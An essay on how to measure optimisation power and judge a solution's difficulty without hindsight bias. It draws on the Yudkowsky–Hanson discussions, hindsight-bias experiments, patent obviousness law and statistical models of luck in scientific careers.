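At a billion steps a second, Levin search would take at least four months to find the uniform string, but a person who reads Ord's rule can write the program in a minute. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) attributes the method's limited practical use to its huge constant factor. The factor is about 2<sup>l</sup> for a program of l bits, so a program ten bits longer takes about a thousand times as long to find. People avoid most of this searching because they don't treat all short programs alike. *The New AI* allows for this by giving each program a starting probability, which represents the searcher's initial bias and need not depend on length.

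Program length also depends on the programming language. A language with a single instruction for "write a pleasant song" would make the song as easy as the uniform string. Yudkowsky in effect imagined a mind like this, which finds it easy to sing MP3s. The shortest programs for the same output in two languages differ in length by at most the length of a translator between the languages, but a translator may be long. Choosing the simplest possible language would not remove this dependence if, as Ord argued in another discussion, there is no way to measure how simple a language or machine is without already assuming one. That seems correct, so even the best of these measures needs a choice of reference point, as the rarity score needs a baseline.

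Solutions are also harder to find when candidates are harder to check. Anyone can check a proposed solution to a formula by putting in the values. Checking a song takes a listener 80 seconds, and listeners disagree. In the travelling salesman problem, checking that a route is shorter than 1,000 kilometres is easy, but checking that no shorter route exists is much harder. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015), which is about measuring the abilities of any kind of agent, adapts Levin search to tasks where results vary by chance. The adapted search runs each candidate several times, and the repeated runs count as part of the task's difficulty.

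### Solved checkers

Shortly before these discussions, researchers had produced a program that plays provably perfect checkers from the normal starting position. Yudkowsky used it in a reductio ad absurdum against David. He argued that if a problem needs no optimisation power once a simple procedure solves it, then playing checkers needs none, because the program plays as mechanically as water runs downhill.

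One reader took him literally and objected that a problem can still need optimisation when its solution is known. Another compared the checkers program to one that finds the shortest path through a maze. It is easier to predict that the maze program will reach the exit than to predict its next turn, whereas a rolling stone's end point isn't always easier to predict than its next movement. A later comment, evidently by Yudkowsky, calls the checkers program a maximally powerful optimiser for its domain, though not necessarily an efficient one.

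Much of the confusion disappears if we distinguish running the program from finding it. The program plays perfectly, so nothing can score higher on outcomes. Running it is easy now that it is finished, but finding it was hard, and most of the credit for that belongs to the researchers.

A judge can use the same distinction to correct a rarity score, by asking what methods the solver had at the start and how much work the easiest of them would have taken. If engineer A's seal had been listed in a table of materials sorted by temperature, A could have looked it up, however few other materials would have worked. If no such table existed and A devised a theory to identify the right material, the theory was the hard part, and a second seal found with it would deserve much less credit. The judge has to rely on what was known at the time, because a method that took years to find can look obvious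 afterwards.

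## Judging difficulty once the answer is known

People give little credit for solutions that they could find without effort. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky attributed this to the baseline people use. If a good answer comes to mind at once, it seems probable, so an equally good answer from somebody else doesn't seem improbable either, even though a chimpanzee or a snail might never find it. People are in effect comparing the answer with a person's first ideas instead of with random choice. Random hand movements would almost never put a key in a lock and turn it, so opening a door scores many bits by Yudkowsky's measure, but roughly none when compared with what any adult would do. Yudkowsky thought in 2008 that this partly explained why people said AI had made no progress, since programs still found worse solutions than the ones people find obvious.

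How impressive a solution seems depends on the judge, so a chess master and a beginner will admire different moves. This needn't be a mistake. Someone hiring an engineer can reasonably measure candidates against an average engineer, since a score that rewarded them for being able to open doors would be no use. Judgements become less reliable when the judge has already seen the answer, because it then comes to mind without effort and the judge can easily mistake remembering it for being able to work it out.

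Hindsight can also make an optimiser look *more* powerful than it was. Most of the major groups of animals first appear as fossils in the Cambrian explosion, a little over 500 million years ago. In *Observing Optimization*, Yudkowsky recalled a dispute about this period. One side called it a "sudden burst of creativity" and wondered why evolution had been so much slower since. The other side replied that today's groups did separate then, but that the differences between them were still small. Suppose one small sea creature was an ancestor of the beetles and a similar one was an ancestor of the horses. A biologist alive at the time might have recorded two similar species, whereas we see the founding of two major branches of life. Anyone who judges Cambrian evolution by beetles and horses is crediting it with changes that took another 500 million years. Yudkowsky named neither side and gave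 no measurements, so his account doesn't settle how fast Cambrian evolution was.

### Experiments with known outcomes

The classic experiments are in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). Students in Israel read a description, about 150 words long, of an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. They then gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a final sentence stating one of the outcomes as fact. Each of these groups was given a different outcome, so three of them read something false.

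The table gives the average estimates of the 100 students who did this in English. The last column shows how many bits somebody would lose for bringing about each outcome if the judge already knew it, using the estimates as baseline probabilities.

| Outcome | Estimate without knowing | Estimate when told it happened | Bits lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% | 0.8 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% | 0.9 |
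| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% | 0.6 |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% | 1.1 |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events. The estimate rose every time, by 10.8 percentage points on average, and the odds roughly doubled. The odds rose most for the outcomes that had seemed least likely, which is a problem for anyone scoring rare solutions. But no outcome started below 6%, so we can't tell from these results what would happen to the estimate for a one-in-a-million solution.

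Other students learned the outcome and had to answer as if they didn't know it, but their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. Another group had to guess what uninformed students had answered, and those who knew the outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't. Neither figure is significantly smaller than 10.8, so the instruction to ignore the outcome achieved little.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The description mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while students who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. Fischhoff compared looking back with solving a maze from the exit, which hides the places where one could have got lost. Engineer A's seal took 400 prototypes, but someone who reads the final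 design sees which property of the material mattered and not the others that A had to consider.

Some of the shift might be legitimate learning. Fischhoff pointed out that someone who knew of four such wars, two of them won by the Gurkhas, should raise the estimate of a Gurkha victory after hearing of a third win. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a related finding by Groß, Kreis and colleagues (2023). When people learned the true values of some objects, they misremembered their earlier guesses about *other* objects of the same kind as closer to the truth, and their guesses about new objects improved. So the bias may be a by-product of useful learning. It is still an error when judging a solver, who lacked the knowledge the judge has since gained.

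### Anagrams and their solutions

In 1996, Colleen Kelley and Larry Jacoby studied the question using problem-solving rather than historical events. Their participants read some words, solved anagrams of those words and of others, and judged how hard each anagram would be for other people. Nussinson and Koriat's *Correcting experience-based judgments* (2008) extended the method to test whether a warning helps.

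In one experiment, 48 students saw a list of 44 five-letter words, each for two seconds. They later rated 88 anagrams, half of which had a solution on the list. They typically solved an anagram in 2.5 seconds if its solution was on the list and in 4.3 seconds if it wasn't. Students who hadn't heard about the connection also rated the anagrams with listed solutions as easier for *other* students (95 against 112 on a scale from 1 to 255), although those students wouldn't have seen the list.

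The other half of the students knew about the connection and were told to allow for it. After solving each anagram, they said whether they recognised the solution from the list. They rated the anagrams whose solutions they recognised at 114 and the others at 118, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But they failed to recognise 29% of the words they had read. When Nussinson and Koriat sorted the anagrams by whether the students had read the solutions beforehand, those with previously read solutions had lower ratings in both groups.

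In a last test, students had three seconds to say which of two equally hard anagrams would be harder for others. They picked the familiar one as harder 40% of the time and an unfamiliar one 47% of the time, and the warned and unwarned groups gave similar answers. Nussinson and Koriat concluded that the warning had changed the judgement but not the feeling of ease behind it. This is a problem for experts judging a solution in their own field, who may have heard half the idea in a talk years ago and forgotten it.

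### How large the bias is

Hindsight bias is weaker in the average experiment than Yudkowsky's definition implies. His post *Hindsight bias* says that people who know an answer "vastly overestimate" how predictable it was. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and judging it likelier, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. A correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations, so the two results are close. If estimates follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.39 means that a typical person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65% of those who don't.

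Guilbault and colleagues also found that hindsight bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in other studies. Some studies have reduced it, including *Shared Visual Attention Reduces Hindsight Bias* by Wu, Shimojo and colleagues, but a judge shouldn't count on a general remedy.

Two recent attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment, in which students had to ignore the outcome, got different results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen et al., 2021) found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations with 890 participants. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda et al., 2025) found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 standard deviations when all the comparisons were combined. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists another failure to replicate, but this is probably the same Brazilian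 study, because the entry quotes almost the same sentence about the results. The bias seems real, given the number of studies that have found it, but its size in any particular case is hard to predict.

### How patent law asks the question

Patent offices and courts routinely have to judge difficulty in hindsight. A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly, which is wasted on an advance that somebody would soon have made anyway. Mandel's *A Nonobvious Comparison* (2016) sets out the American rule that an inventor can't have a patent if the invention as a whole would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field before the application date.

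This rule specifies much of what a baseline needs. It sets the solver, who is neither a genius nor the judge, and the date, which Karshtedt (2021) stresses in *Nonobviousness*. But it doesn't specify how unlikely an ordinary engineer must have been to find the invention. Neither Congress nor the courts have defined "obvious". Judge Learned Hand called the test that preceded this rule "as fugitive, impalpable, wayward, and vague a phantom" as any in the law.

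Judges also have to imagine how someone with training they lack would think. Geers (2010) quotes a 1960 warning from an appeals court that judges who rely on themselves here substitute their "ignorance" for the knowledge of people in the trade. Mandel compared decisions at the patent office and in the courts and found that similarly placed decision-makers disagreed strikingly often. Technical training didn't appear to make anyone better at taking the ordinary engineer's point of view, though it may slightly reduce hindsight bias.

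*Graham v. John Deere* (1966) concerned a clamp that let the shank of a plough give way when it struck a stone. The Supreme Court found the clamp obvious and laid down the procedure that American courts still use:

1. Establish what the earlier technology, or "prior art", contained.
2. Identify the differences between the prior art and the invention.
3. Establish the level of ordinary skill in the field.
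4. Decide against this background whether the invention would have been obvious.

The Court added that commercial success, a long-felt need and the failures of others might help show how the invention came about. In *United States v. Adams*, decided the same day, it upheld a patent on a battery that experts had at first not believed in. Mandel complains that while the first three steps are questions of fact, the fourth just restates the question the test is meant to answer.

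The specialist appeals court for patents later added a safeguard against hindsight. Almost any invention looks like a combination of old parts once people have seen it, so the court required anyone who called a combination obvious to show some teaching, suggestion or motivation to put the parts together. *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007) tested this rule. According to *Remixing Obviousness* (Miller, 2008), one earlier patent covered an adjustable car pedal and another covered a sensor mounted on a pedal to control the throttle by computer. The disputed invention put a sensor on an adjustable pedal.

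The Supreme Court found it obvious and rejected the rigid use of the rule. There must still be a reason to combine the parts, but it can come from market demand or common sense as well as from a document. Carmakers were moving to computer-controlled throttles, so a designer of adjustable pedals had good reason to add a sensor. The Court also said that an invention may be obvious because it was "obvious to try", if there was a known need and a limited number of identified, predictable options. In effect, this is an estimate of search effort. If there are ten known options and an ordinary engineer would test them all within a week, the one that works is easy to find, however many other designs are imaginable.

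*Cycles of Obviousness* (Holte and Sichelman, 2019) reports that courts then found inventions obvious substantially more often, though Mandel's figures suggest that they later drifted back towards their earlier practice. Much of the change probably came from the judges rather than from the difficulty of the inventions, though the mix of patents reaching court may also have changed.

### The European procedure

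The European Patent Office uses a more structured method, the problem-solution approach:

1. Choose the closest prior art, usually a document with a similar purpose and most of the same features.
2. Identify what the invention does differently and what technical effect this has. State the task of achieving that effect as the "objective technical problem", without hinting at the solution.
3. Ask whether a skilled person who started from that document and faced that problem *would* have arrived at the invention, not just whether the person *could* have.

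Suppose A's seal works because it contains a certain mineral powder, and the closest prior art is a rubber seal that cracks in the cold. A fair statement of the problem is "Make a seal that holds at this temperature". "Find a powder that stops the rubber from cracking" is unfair because it reveals part of the answer, which is to use a powder.

The distinction between "would" and "could" also comes up in American courts. The course slides *Patent Law* discuss *Arkie Lures*, a case about a plastic fishing lure with salt in it. Fish like the salt and hold on to the lure for longer. Anyone *could* have mixed in salt, but people in the industry expected it to spoil the surface, and it could cause explosions during manufacture. The relevant question was whether adding salt was obvious given what they believed.

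Hindsight can still enter at the first step. The examiner already knows the invention when choosing the closest document, whereas the inventor could not tell which of the many available documents would turn out to be close. The second step can also hide an achievement if the inventor's best idea was identifying the problem. IPWatchdog's *Hindsight Bias* (2021) reports that only 45 of about 25,200 European decisions on this requirement contain the word "hindsight". That count may be a poor measure of how often the boards consider hindsight, since they often write "ex post facto analysis" instead.

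### Mandel's mock jurors

Mandel (2006), in *Patently Non-Obvious*, tested whether people can make this judgement. Mock jurors read about a problem and the technology available for solving it. Some were also told what the inventor had done, and they judged the solution obvious far more often than those who weren't. Mandel found the distortion much larger than expected, and larger than in other kinds of legal judgement. An explicit warning about hindsight bias didn't reduce it, and evidence of the kind listed in *Graham*, such as commercial success, didn't eliminate it.

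A summary on the patent-law weblog 271 Blog (2006) adds that jurors who deliberated together were as biased as jurors who answered alone. Judges were no better than jurors, and patent examiners were better by only 0.2 standard deviations.

The experiment shows that knowing the invention changes the verdict. It doesn't show which verdict was right. The foresight group is free of hindsight, but its members don't have ordinary skill in the field, and a layperson who can't think of a solution may call a problem hard even when any engineer in the field would solve it quickly.

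In *Patently Non-Obvious II*, Mandel tested the legal rules. The requirement for a suggestion or motivation didn't lead people to call obvious inventions non-obvious, which its critics had feared it would. But the results didn't show that it reduces hindsight bias in the way its supporters usually claim. The *Graham* steps didn't solve the problem of hindsight bias either. This is not very surprising, because the second step requires people to compare the prior art with the invention, so they have to know the invention before they reach a verdict.

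Mandel therefore recommended splitting the decision into two stages, and 271 Blog reports that this gave far more accurate results than current methods. Jurors would first consider the problem without knowing the invention, then learn what it was and write down reasons why the inventor might not have achieved it. The English judge Lord Justice Arnold has proposed a similar method for expert witnesses, which Smart & Biggar's *Avoiding the hindsight trap in the context of a patent obviousness analysis* calls "sequential unmasking". The experts first describe the common knowledge of their field, then read the prior art and say which steps would be obvious, and only then see the patent.

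### Sales as evidence of difficulty

Commercial success is a form of impact, yet *Graham* allows it as evidence of how hard an invention was. The American law professor Edmund Kitch set out the reasoning in 1966, in order to criticise it. It has four steps:

1. The product sells because of the invention.
2. Other firms could see beforehand that such a product would sell.
3. They therefore tried to make one.
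4. They failed, because otherwise they would have been first.

When all four steps hold, sales are good evidence. Businesses look hard for easy profits, so an easy invention with a large and visible market shouldn't go unmade for years. Sales figures also don't depend on a judge's sense of what is obvious.

But a product can sell because of its advertising, price, brand or place on the shelf. American courts therefore ask for a connection between the success and the invention, which addresses only the first step. The other three can fail because of timing. If the demand was new, nobody had a reason to try earlier, and the winner may just have been the quickest. Rivals may also have seen the demand but decided that the product would cost too much to make.

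Sales alone are weak evidence that a product was hard to invent, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 50 new products were hard to invent and 50 were easy, and that 15 of the hard ones and ten of the easy ones become best-sellers. The chance that a best-seller was hard to invent is then 15 in 25, or 60%, only slightly above the 50% one would have guessed without the sales figures. Now suppose that competent rivals had tried and failed to make 12 of the 15 hard best-sellers, but only one of the ten easy ones. Of the 13 best-sellers that rivals had failed to make, 12, or 92%, were hard to invent. Most of the evidence comes from the rivals' failures, so it is better to look for those directly.

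### Checks against hindsight

A judge who wants to know how hard A's seal was to find should begin with what people knew when A started, by collecting only the tables, papers and tools that existed on that date. This collection will miss knowledge that nobody wrote down. For example, a material might have been well known among people who repair such instruments without appearing in any paper. The collection may also include facts that were public but unknown to anyone who could use them, such as one published in an obscure journal.

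The judge should then write down an expectation before reading A's solution, such as a 5% chance that another specialist would find a good seal within six months. If 40% seems right after reading the solution, hindsight would have removed three bits from the score. The judge needs a good reason to depart from the written figure, such as an overlooked table of materials. An estimate made in advance is free of hindsight but can still be wrong. For example, people think that pronounceable anagrams are easier to solve than others, but Jarrett (2015), in *Here's what we get completely wrong*, reports that they are harder.

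It is therefore better to have fresh solvers attempt the problem than to have them rate its difficulty. IPWatchdog gives the informal example of a riddle about a bar code for sheep. The answer, "baa code", seems childishly easy once heard, but the people asked couldn't find it, even after being reminded of the sound a sheep makes. For the seal, the solvers would be materials engineers who haven't heard of A's work, using the sources and tools available when A started.

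A few solvers can support only a modest claim. If they work independently and all fail, the chance that a solver like them would succeed has these upper limits, with 95% confidence:

| Solvers who all fail | Chance of success is at most | Score is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 0.7 bits |
| 10 | 26% | 1.9 bits |
| 30 | 10% | 3.4 bits |

These bits use a competent engineer as the baseline, so one can't compare them with a score based on random choice. The test also doesn't account for time and motivation. A spent six months on the seal, so volunteers who give up after an afternoon prove little about how hard it was. Once a solution is well known, it may be impossible to find skilled people who haven't absorbed some of it.

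Earlier failed attempts are a natural version of the same test, with solvers who cared about the result. Specialists had failed to find A's seal for years, which is strong evidence that the problem was hard if they were competent and tried different things. If ten laboratories all copied the same mistaken theory, their results should count as closer to one failure than to ten. Failures also tend to go unrecorded, so a judge who finds none can't conclude that there were none. A failure in 1990 is also weak evidence that the problem was hard for a solver in 2020 who had a better microscope.

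The number of years a problem stood open is the easiest figure to find, but it is easily misread. The count should start only when people wanted a solution and had the parts to build one. Adjustable pedals were old by the time of the KSR dispute, but designers had little reason to put a sensor on one until cars had computer-controlled throttles. The number of people working on the problem also matters. Two years in which 50 teams competed for a prize without success are better evidence of difficulty than a century in which one amateur occasionally thought about the problem.

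### Problems that nobody had tried

Someone who guards against hindsight can make the opposite error and judge a solution hard because nobody had found it before, when perhaps nobody had looked. The "confirm" button on engineer B's ticket machine may have been in the wrong place for 15 years while ten million people a day pressed it twice. Moving it would then have met a long-felt need and brought an enormous benefit. But if no one had the job of improving the screen, nobody tried and failed during those 15 years, and any colleague given the job would have moved the button in ten minutes.

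It helps to ask why nobody had tried. With the salted lure, people in the industry had thought about it and had reasons to expect failure, so the inventor had to doubt what the trade believed or find a way round it. That is part of the difficulty, even if mixing in the salt took an afternoon. With the button, the only obstacle was that nobody was paying attention. Some easily solved problems are very hard to notice, so noticing them can itself be the achievement. In those cases the judge has to score the noticing separately. Fresh solvers can test that too, if they are given the ticket machine and a day to watch people use it, without any hint that the button is the problem.

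## Separating ability from wealth, computing power and luck

A score in bits measures the outcome an optimiser reaches, and a good outcome may come from the optimiser's position rather than its ability. In 2012 Armstrong pointed out that an idiot king has more optimisation power than a brilliant peasant. If both want a bridge over the same river, the king can order one and the peasant can't. Likewise, a naive search program running on computers all over the internet outscores a much better program on Colossus, the British code-breaking machine of the 1940s. Armstrong didn't consider this a drawback, because he wanted to measure how powerful a system actually is, but it is a drawback for anyone using the score to choose who should design a bridge.

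A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that gets you a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but pressing the first scores vastly more bits. The commenter objected that the measure depends only on which world results, not on how hard it was to reach from the agent's starting point.

A different baseline removes much of the problem. Suppose that without any buttons the best world would have a probability of one in 2<sup>1000</sup>. Whoever presses the right button scores 1,000 bits against that baseline, but only one bit compared with someone who presses one of the same two buttons at random. The other 999 bits are due to whoever built the button. For the king, the matching baseline is an ordinary person on the same throne. That is much harder to estimate, because a king has far more than two choices and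 few ordinary people have been king.

In a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, Hanson asked how the measure differed from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't equate intelligence with a raw number of bits in an arbitrary domain, and that his next post would address this. Another reader suggested that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, as when somebody buys an iPhone designed by clever engineers instead of inventing one. This explains where the buyer's bits of optimisation come from, but the buyer still couldn't design a phone.

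The question was awkward for Yudkowsky, who would soon tell Hanson that growth rates don't measure optimisation. His own score leaves out the stakes, and it leaves out how many laboratories buy engineer A's seal if the judge defines the outcome as the seal itself. But if the judge defines the outcome as "every laboratory has a working seal", A's prices, sales staff and competitors all affect the score. A's budget, equipment and luck affect it under either definition. So the score still depends on much of what the argument against impact was meant to exclude.

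### Dividing by the resources used

Yudkowsky had suggested a correction a month earlier, in *Optimization*. A senior AI researcher had proposed measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory input. Yudkowsky thought this counted resources as if they were results. He would instead divide a system's optimisation power by the resources it used. According to the summary in *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, his later version also allowed dividing by the amount of optimisation that had already gone into the solver.

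Some correction of this kind is necessary because, without one, trying every possibility usually counts as the best method, as Tyler had observed, and natural selection looks as intelligent as human engineers. Yudkowsky thought that if engineers had 3.85 billion years and 10<sup>44</sup> experiments, their products would be overwhelmingly superior to biology's. This is plausible, but nobody can test it.

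Earlier optimisation is even harder to count than computing time. One of his readers wrote that he might manage to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but on a desert island he could probably build only a litter, or maybe a wooden bicycle. The internet and the junkyard contain the work of millions of people, and there is no obvious way to decide how much of it went into one vehicle. The reader also asked whether anyone could say if a wagon in 1850 took more optimisation than a car in 1950.

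Hanson objected that simply dividing by resources makes little sense, and in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* Yudkowsky agreed that the method was very naive. He compared one mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion operations with another that gets 80 bits from two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but he didn't think this made them equally well designed, and guessed that the 80-bit mind was probably better.

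A random search that tested one candidate per operation would average 40.7 bits after a trillion operations, by the formula for the best of *N* draws. That is slightly more than the 40-bit mind. After two trillion operations, it would average 41.7 bits. To reach 80 bits by guessing, it would need roughly 600 billion times as many operations as the 80-bit mind used.

Division also favours solvers that hardly try:

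| Random trials | Average score in bits | Bits per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| 1,000 | 10.80 | 0.011 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.76 | 0.00002 |

This ratio is highest for a searcher that guesses once and stops, because the score is logarithmic and the resources are not. It makes more sense to subtract what random search would have scored with the same resources, which leaves about −0.7 bits for the 40-bit mind and 38.3 for the 80-bit mind. This changes the baseline again, from one random choice to random search on the same budget.

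For natural selection, the best of 10<sup>44</sup> random trials would average 147 bits, about the rarity of one exact sequence of 73 DNA letters. Organisms depend on many genes, each far longer than that, so natural selection has almost certainly done much better than random trials would, even if engineers would do better still. However, subtraction only works for resources that can be converted into a number of trials, such as computing time or prototypes, so it can't measure the advantage of holding a throne. It also doesn't correct for problems that are easy to search, so the program that writes ten million zeros would keep nearly all its bits.

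One reader of *How to measure optimisation power* was told that the score already implicitly includes the use of resources such as processor cycles and memory, presumably because a system that wastes them ends up with a worse outcome. That is true of a given system with given resources, but it doesn't help a judge predict what the system would do with different ones.

It also matters whether the judge counts resources owned or resources used. If owned resources count, giving a million dollars to someone who can solve a problem for five dollars lowers their measured ability, even though they can still solve it for five. Counting only what the solver spent avoids this error, though it can miss the advantage of knowing they could afford to fail.

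### Hanson's production function

Hanson suggested using a production function instead, as economists do. It describes a system's output on a particular task as a function of its inputs and features:

```
output = f(computing power, time, money, ability, ...)
```

A partial derivative measures how much the output changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. Yudkowsky asked whether this was much less naive than dividing total output by total resources, since it still divides a small change in output by a small change in resources.

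At least for random search, the partial derivative of score with respect to trials is less naive than the ratio of total score to total trials. After a trillion trials, the ratio is about 41 trillionths of a bit per trial, and extrapolating from it would wrongly give another 41 bits for another trillion trials. The partial derivative is only 1.4 trillionths of a bit per extra trial, which is much closer to the one bit that the second trillion adds.

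A production function also shows what is missing from the case of the two minds. One reader noticed that nobody had said how either mind would do with the other's resources. Suppose, with invented figures, that their full records look like this:

| Operations | The 40-bit mind | The 80-bit mind |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 trillion | 39 bits | 10 bits |
| 1 trillion | 40 bits | 25 bits |
| 2 trillion | 41 bits | 80 bits |

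The 80-bit mind is then far better with a large budget and far worse with a small one. The reader proposed treating the ability to use additional resources as a separate dimension of intelligence. Additional resources might also make a mind worse, just as ten times as many memories might overwhelm a person.

Hanson wrote that the hard part of his own method is grouping many different tasks and inputs into a few sensible categories, and then deciding which features of the system count as its intelligence. Researchers have studied how people's output varies with IQ when their other inputs are in a normal range. Hanson found even this difficult and had no clear idea how to extend it to arbitrary systems.

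Yudkowsky argued that economists usually deal with things that come in interchangeable units, such as tonnes of steel, but ideas don't. Two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. If he wrote an essay by drawing on a thousand different memories, he couldn't say how much of a resource he had used or how much output he had produced.

Economists can add up unlike things by using market prices. Yudkowsky objected that this only passes the problem to hedge funds and other buyers, who have to value things themselves, so a society with stupid hedge funds gets stupid prices. It would also be circular to measure an economy's intelligence by prices it set itself. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had proposed a kind of internal price. If a mind divides its computing power well, moving a little from one task to another won't improve the result, so its choices show what each resource is worth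 to it. But an observer who sees a mind trade two units of processing for one unit of memory can't tell whether memory is really worth twice as much or whether the mind uses its processor badly.

Clever solvers also skip steps that economists measure. The rules of chess don't let a player take the opponent's queen off the board by hand, but in a real contest a player could. Yudkowsky wanted a measure that gave credit for such shortcuts. An economist who counted good moves would miss this one, and one who measured everything in money would have the same trouble with an AI that found a way to do without money. Hanson replied that a production function leaves out some relevant details but is still far closer to reality than dividing by resources. He added that without market prices, Yudkowsky would find it even harder to group and measure the inputs.

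I think Hanson was right about the form the answer should take, and Yudkowsky was right that nobody can work it out for arbitrary minds. Studies of pay and IQ cover only differences among people, so we can't use them to answer Yudkowsky's question of how much you would pay a chimpanzee to run your hedge fund.

### Solvers that no one can rank

Yudkowsky called his division "handwaving", a reminder to pay attention to resources, and said that he might have to be content with a *partial ordering*. One solver ranks above another if it performs better with the same resources, but for some pairs, neither ranks above the other.

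Suppose engineer C, in a laboratory like A's, finds an equally good seal after 300 prototypes and four months, where A needed 400 prototypes and six months. C ranks above A on this problem. If C had instead needed 900 prototypes but only two months, we couldn't rank them without deciding how to weigh prototypes against months, which is the same problem we met earlier. A judge who knows that the next job has a tight deadline can decide this for that job, but the resulting ranking won't be a general fact about A and C.

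Tests can avoid the problem by fixing the resources in advance. An IQ test sets a time limit and forbids calculators, though it can't remove the effects of education. Contests between Go programs have often let competitors bring their own hardware. This is reasonable if the purpose is to find the winning entry, but the result then depends on both the program and the computer. To learn which *program* is better, testers have to run both on the same machine, preferably at several speeds in case the ranking changes.

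One reader objected that efficiency has no value of its own. The reader argued that a resource is something that could be used for another goal, so an agent pursuing its ultimate goal has no reason to care how efficiently it does so. That may be true for the agent, but someone judging its power still needs to know what resources it used, even if it would have been willing to use ten times more.

### What one result can show

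Winning a lottery at odds of a million to one scores 19.9 bits as an outcome, but buying a ticket is usually a bad way to make money. Another of Armstrong's readers gave this as a reason not to measure optimisation by outcomes achieved. *Measuring Optimization Power* allows for scoring the plan instead, if one knows its likely consequences. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* scores an action by the average score of its possible outcomes. Losing scores zero and happens almost every time, so buying the ticket scores about 0.00002 bits.

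This works for lotteries because the judge knows the odds. If the solver is cleverer than the judge, the judge may have the odds wrong, and a plan that looks reckless may be sound. Yudkowsky noted that the main sign of this would be a solver who consistently does better than the judge predicts, which takes repeated observations to establish.

A score also shares a weakness with *p*-values, because it reflects only the chance of doing at least this well without an optimiser. The judge needs the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of this particular result with an optimiser divided by its probability without one. Ten bits, for example, count against an optimiser that would have scored at least 100. Similarly, a modest success can be evidence *against* a solver's ability if an able solver would have done far better.

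Suppose one engineer in 1,000 is outstanding, and searches as well as someone who picks the best of 1,000 random designs. The other 999 search as well as someone who picks the best of ten. An outstanding engineer has a 62% chance of scoring at least ten bits on a problem, and an ordinary one has a 1% chance, so about ten of the 999 ordinary engineers will do it by luck. If all we know about an engineer is one such result, the chance that the engineer is outstanding is only 6%. After two such results on independent problems it is 80%, and after three it is 99.6%.

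One of Armstrong's readers proposed turning results directly into an estimate of *N*, the number of random options a solver would have had to generate to do this well by keeping the best. Let *p* be the baseline probability of doing at least as well as the solver did. The likelihood of *N* is then

```
L(N) = N(1 − p)^(N − 1)
```

which is highest when *N* is about 1/*p*. For a 20-bit result, the best estimate is about a million options, but anything from 27,000 to 3.9 million is consistent with the result at 95% confidence. That range is over seven bits wide. More results from the same solver narrow it:

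| Independent results | Width of the 95% range for log2 *N* |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 bits |
| 4 | 3.0 bits |
| 10 | 1.8 bits |
| 100 | 0.6 bits |

These figures assume that the solver is equally good at every problem, so real records will be less precise. The number of trials needed also depends on the task, and even a thousand nights of roulette won't identify a good player. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* observed that games range from fair roulette, where intelligence makes no difference, through blackjack to chess and Go.

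Repetition removes only the luck that changes from one trial to the next. An idiot king can order ten bridges and get all ten because he has the same engineers each time. To find out how much his position contributes, the judge has to vary the starting conditions, ideally by giving the king the peasant's tools and the peasant the king's engineers. The reader who brought up the lottery suggested taking the average or the worst outcome over a stated set of starting states. The worst outcome is a harsh standard if one of the states is a desert island, but it shows which solvers depend on their surroundings.

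### Luck in scientific careers

Scientists leave long records of repeated results, so we can estimate how much luck there is in each one. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) studied 2,887 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals for at least 20 years. They measured each paper's impact by the citations it received in its first ten years.

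A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be any of their papers, from the first to the last. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, while John Fenn did his prize-winning work after Yale forced him to retire. Most physicists publish their most-cited paper early or in mid-career, but only because they publish more papers then.

Sinatra and colleagues modelled the impact of a paper as a product:

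```
impact = Q × p
```

Here *Q* is a fixed number for each scientist, and *p* is each paper's luck, drawn from the same distribution for everyone. On a logarithmic scale, the variance of luck was 0.93 and the variance of *Q* was 0.21, so luck accounts for about 82% of the variation between single papers. A scientist whose *Q* is one standard deviation above average gets about 1.6 times as many citations per paper, while a paper one standard deviation luckier than average gets about 2.6 times as many.

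The picture changes when one averages over several papers, because the luck partly cancels. Taking the two variances as given, the share of the variation that comes from *Q* rises like this:

| Papers averaged | Share due to *Q* |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 20 | 82% |
| 50 | 92% |

*Q* was also fairly stable. For 95% of 823 scientists with at least 50 papers, the difference in *Q* between the first and second halves of their careers was within the range expected from chance. Ranking physicists by *Q* identified Nobel laureates better than ranking them by total citations, number of papers or most-cited paper.

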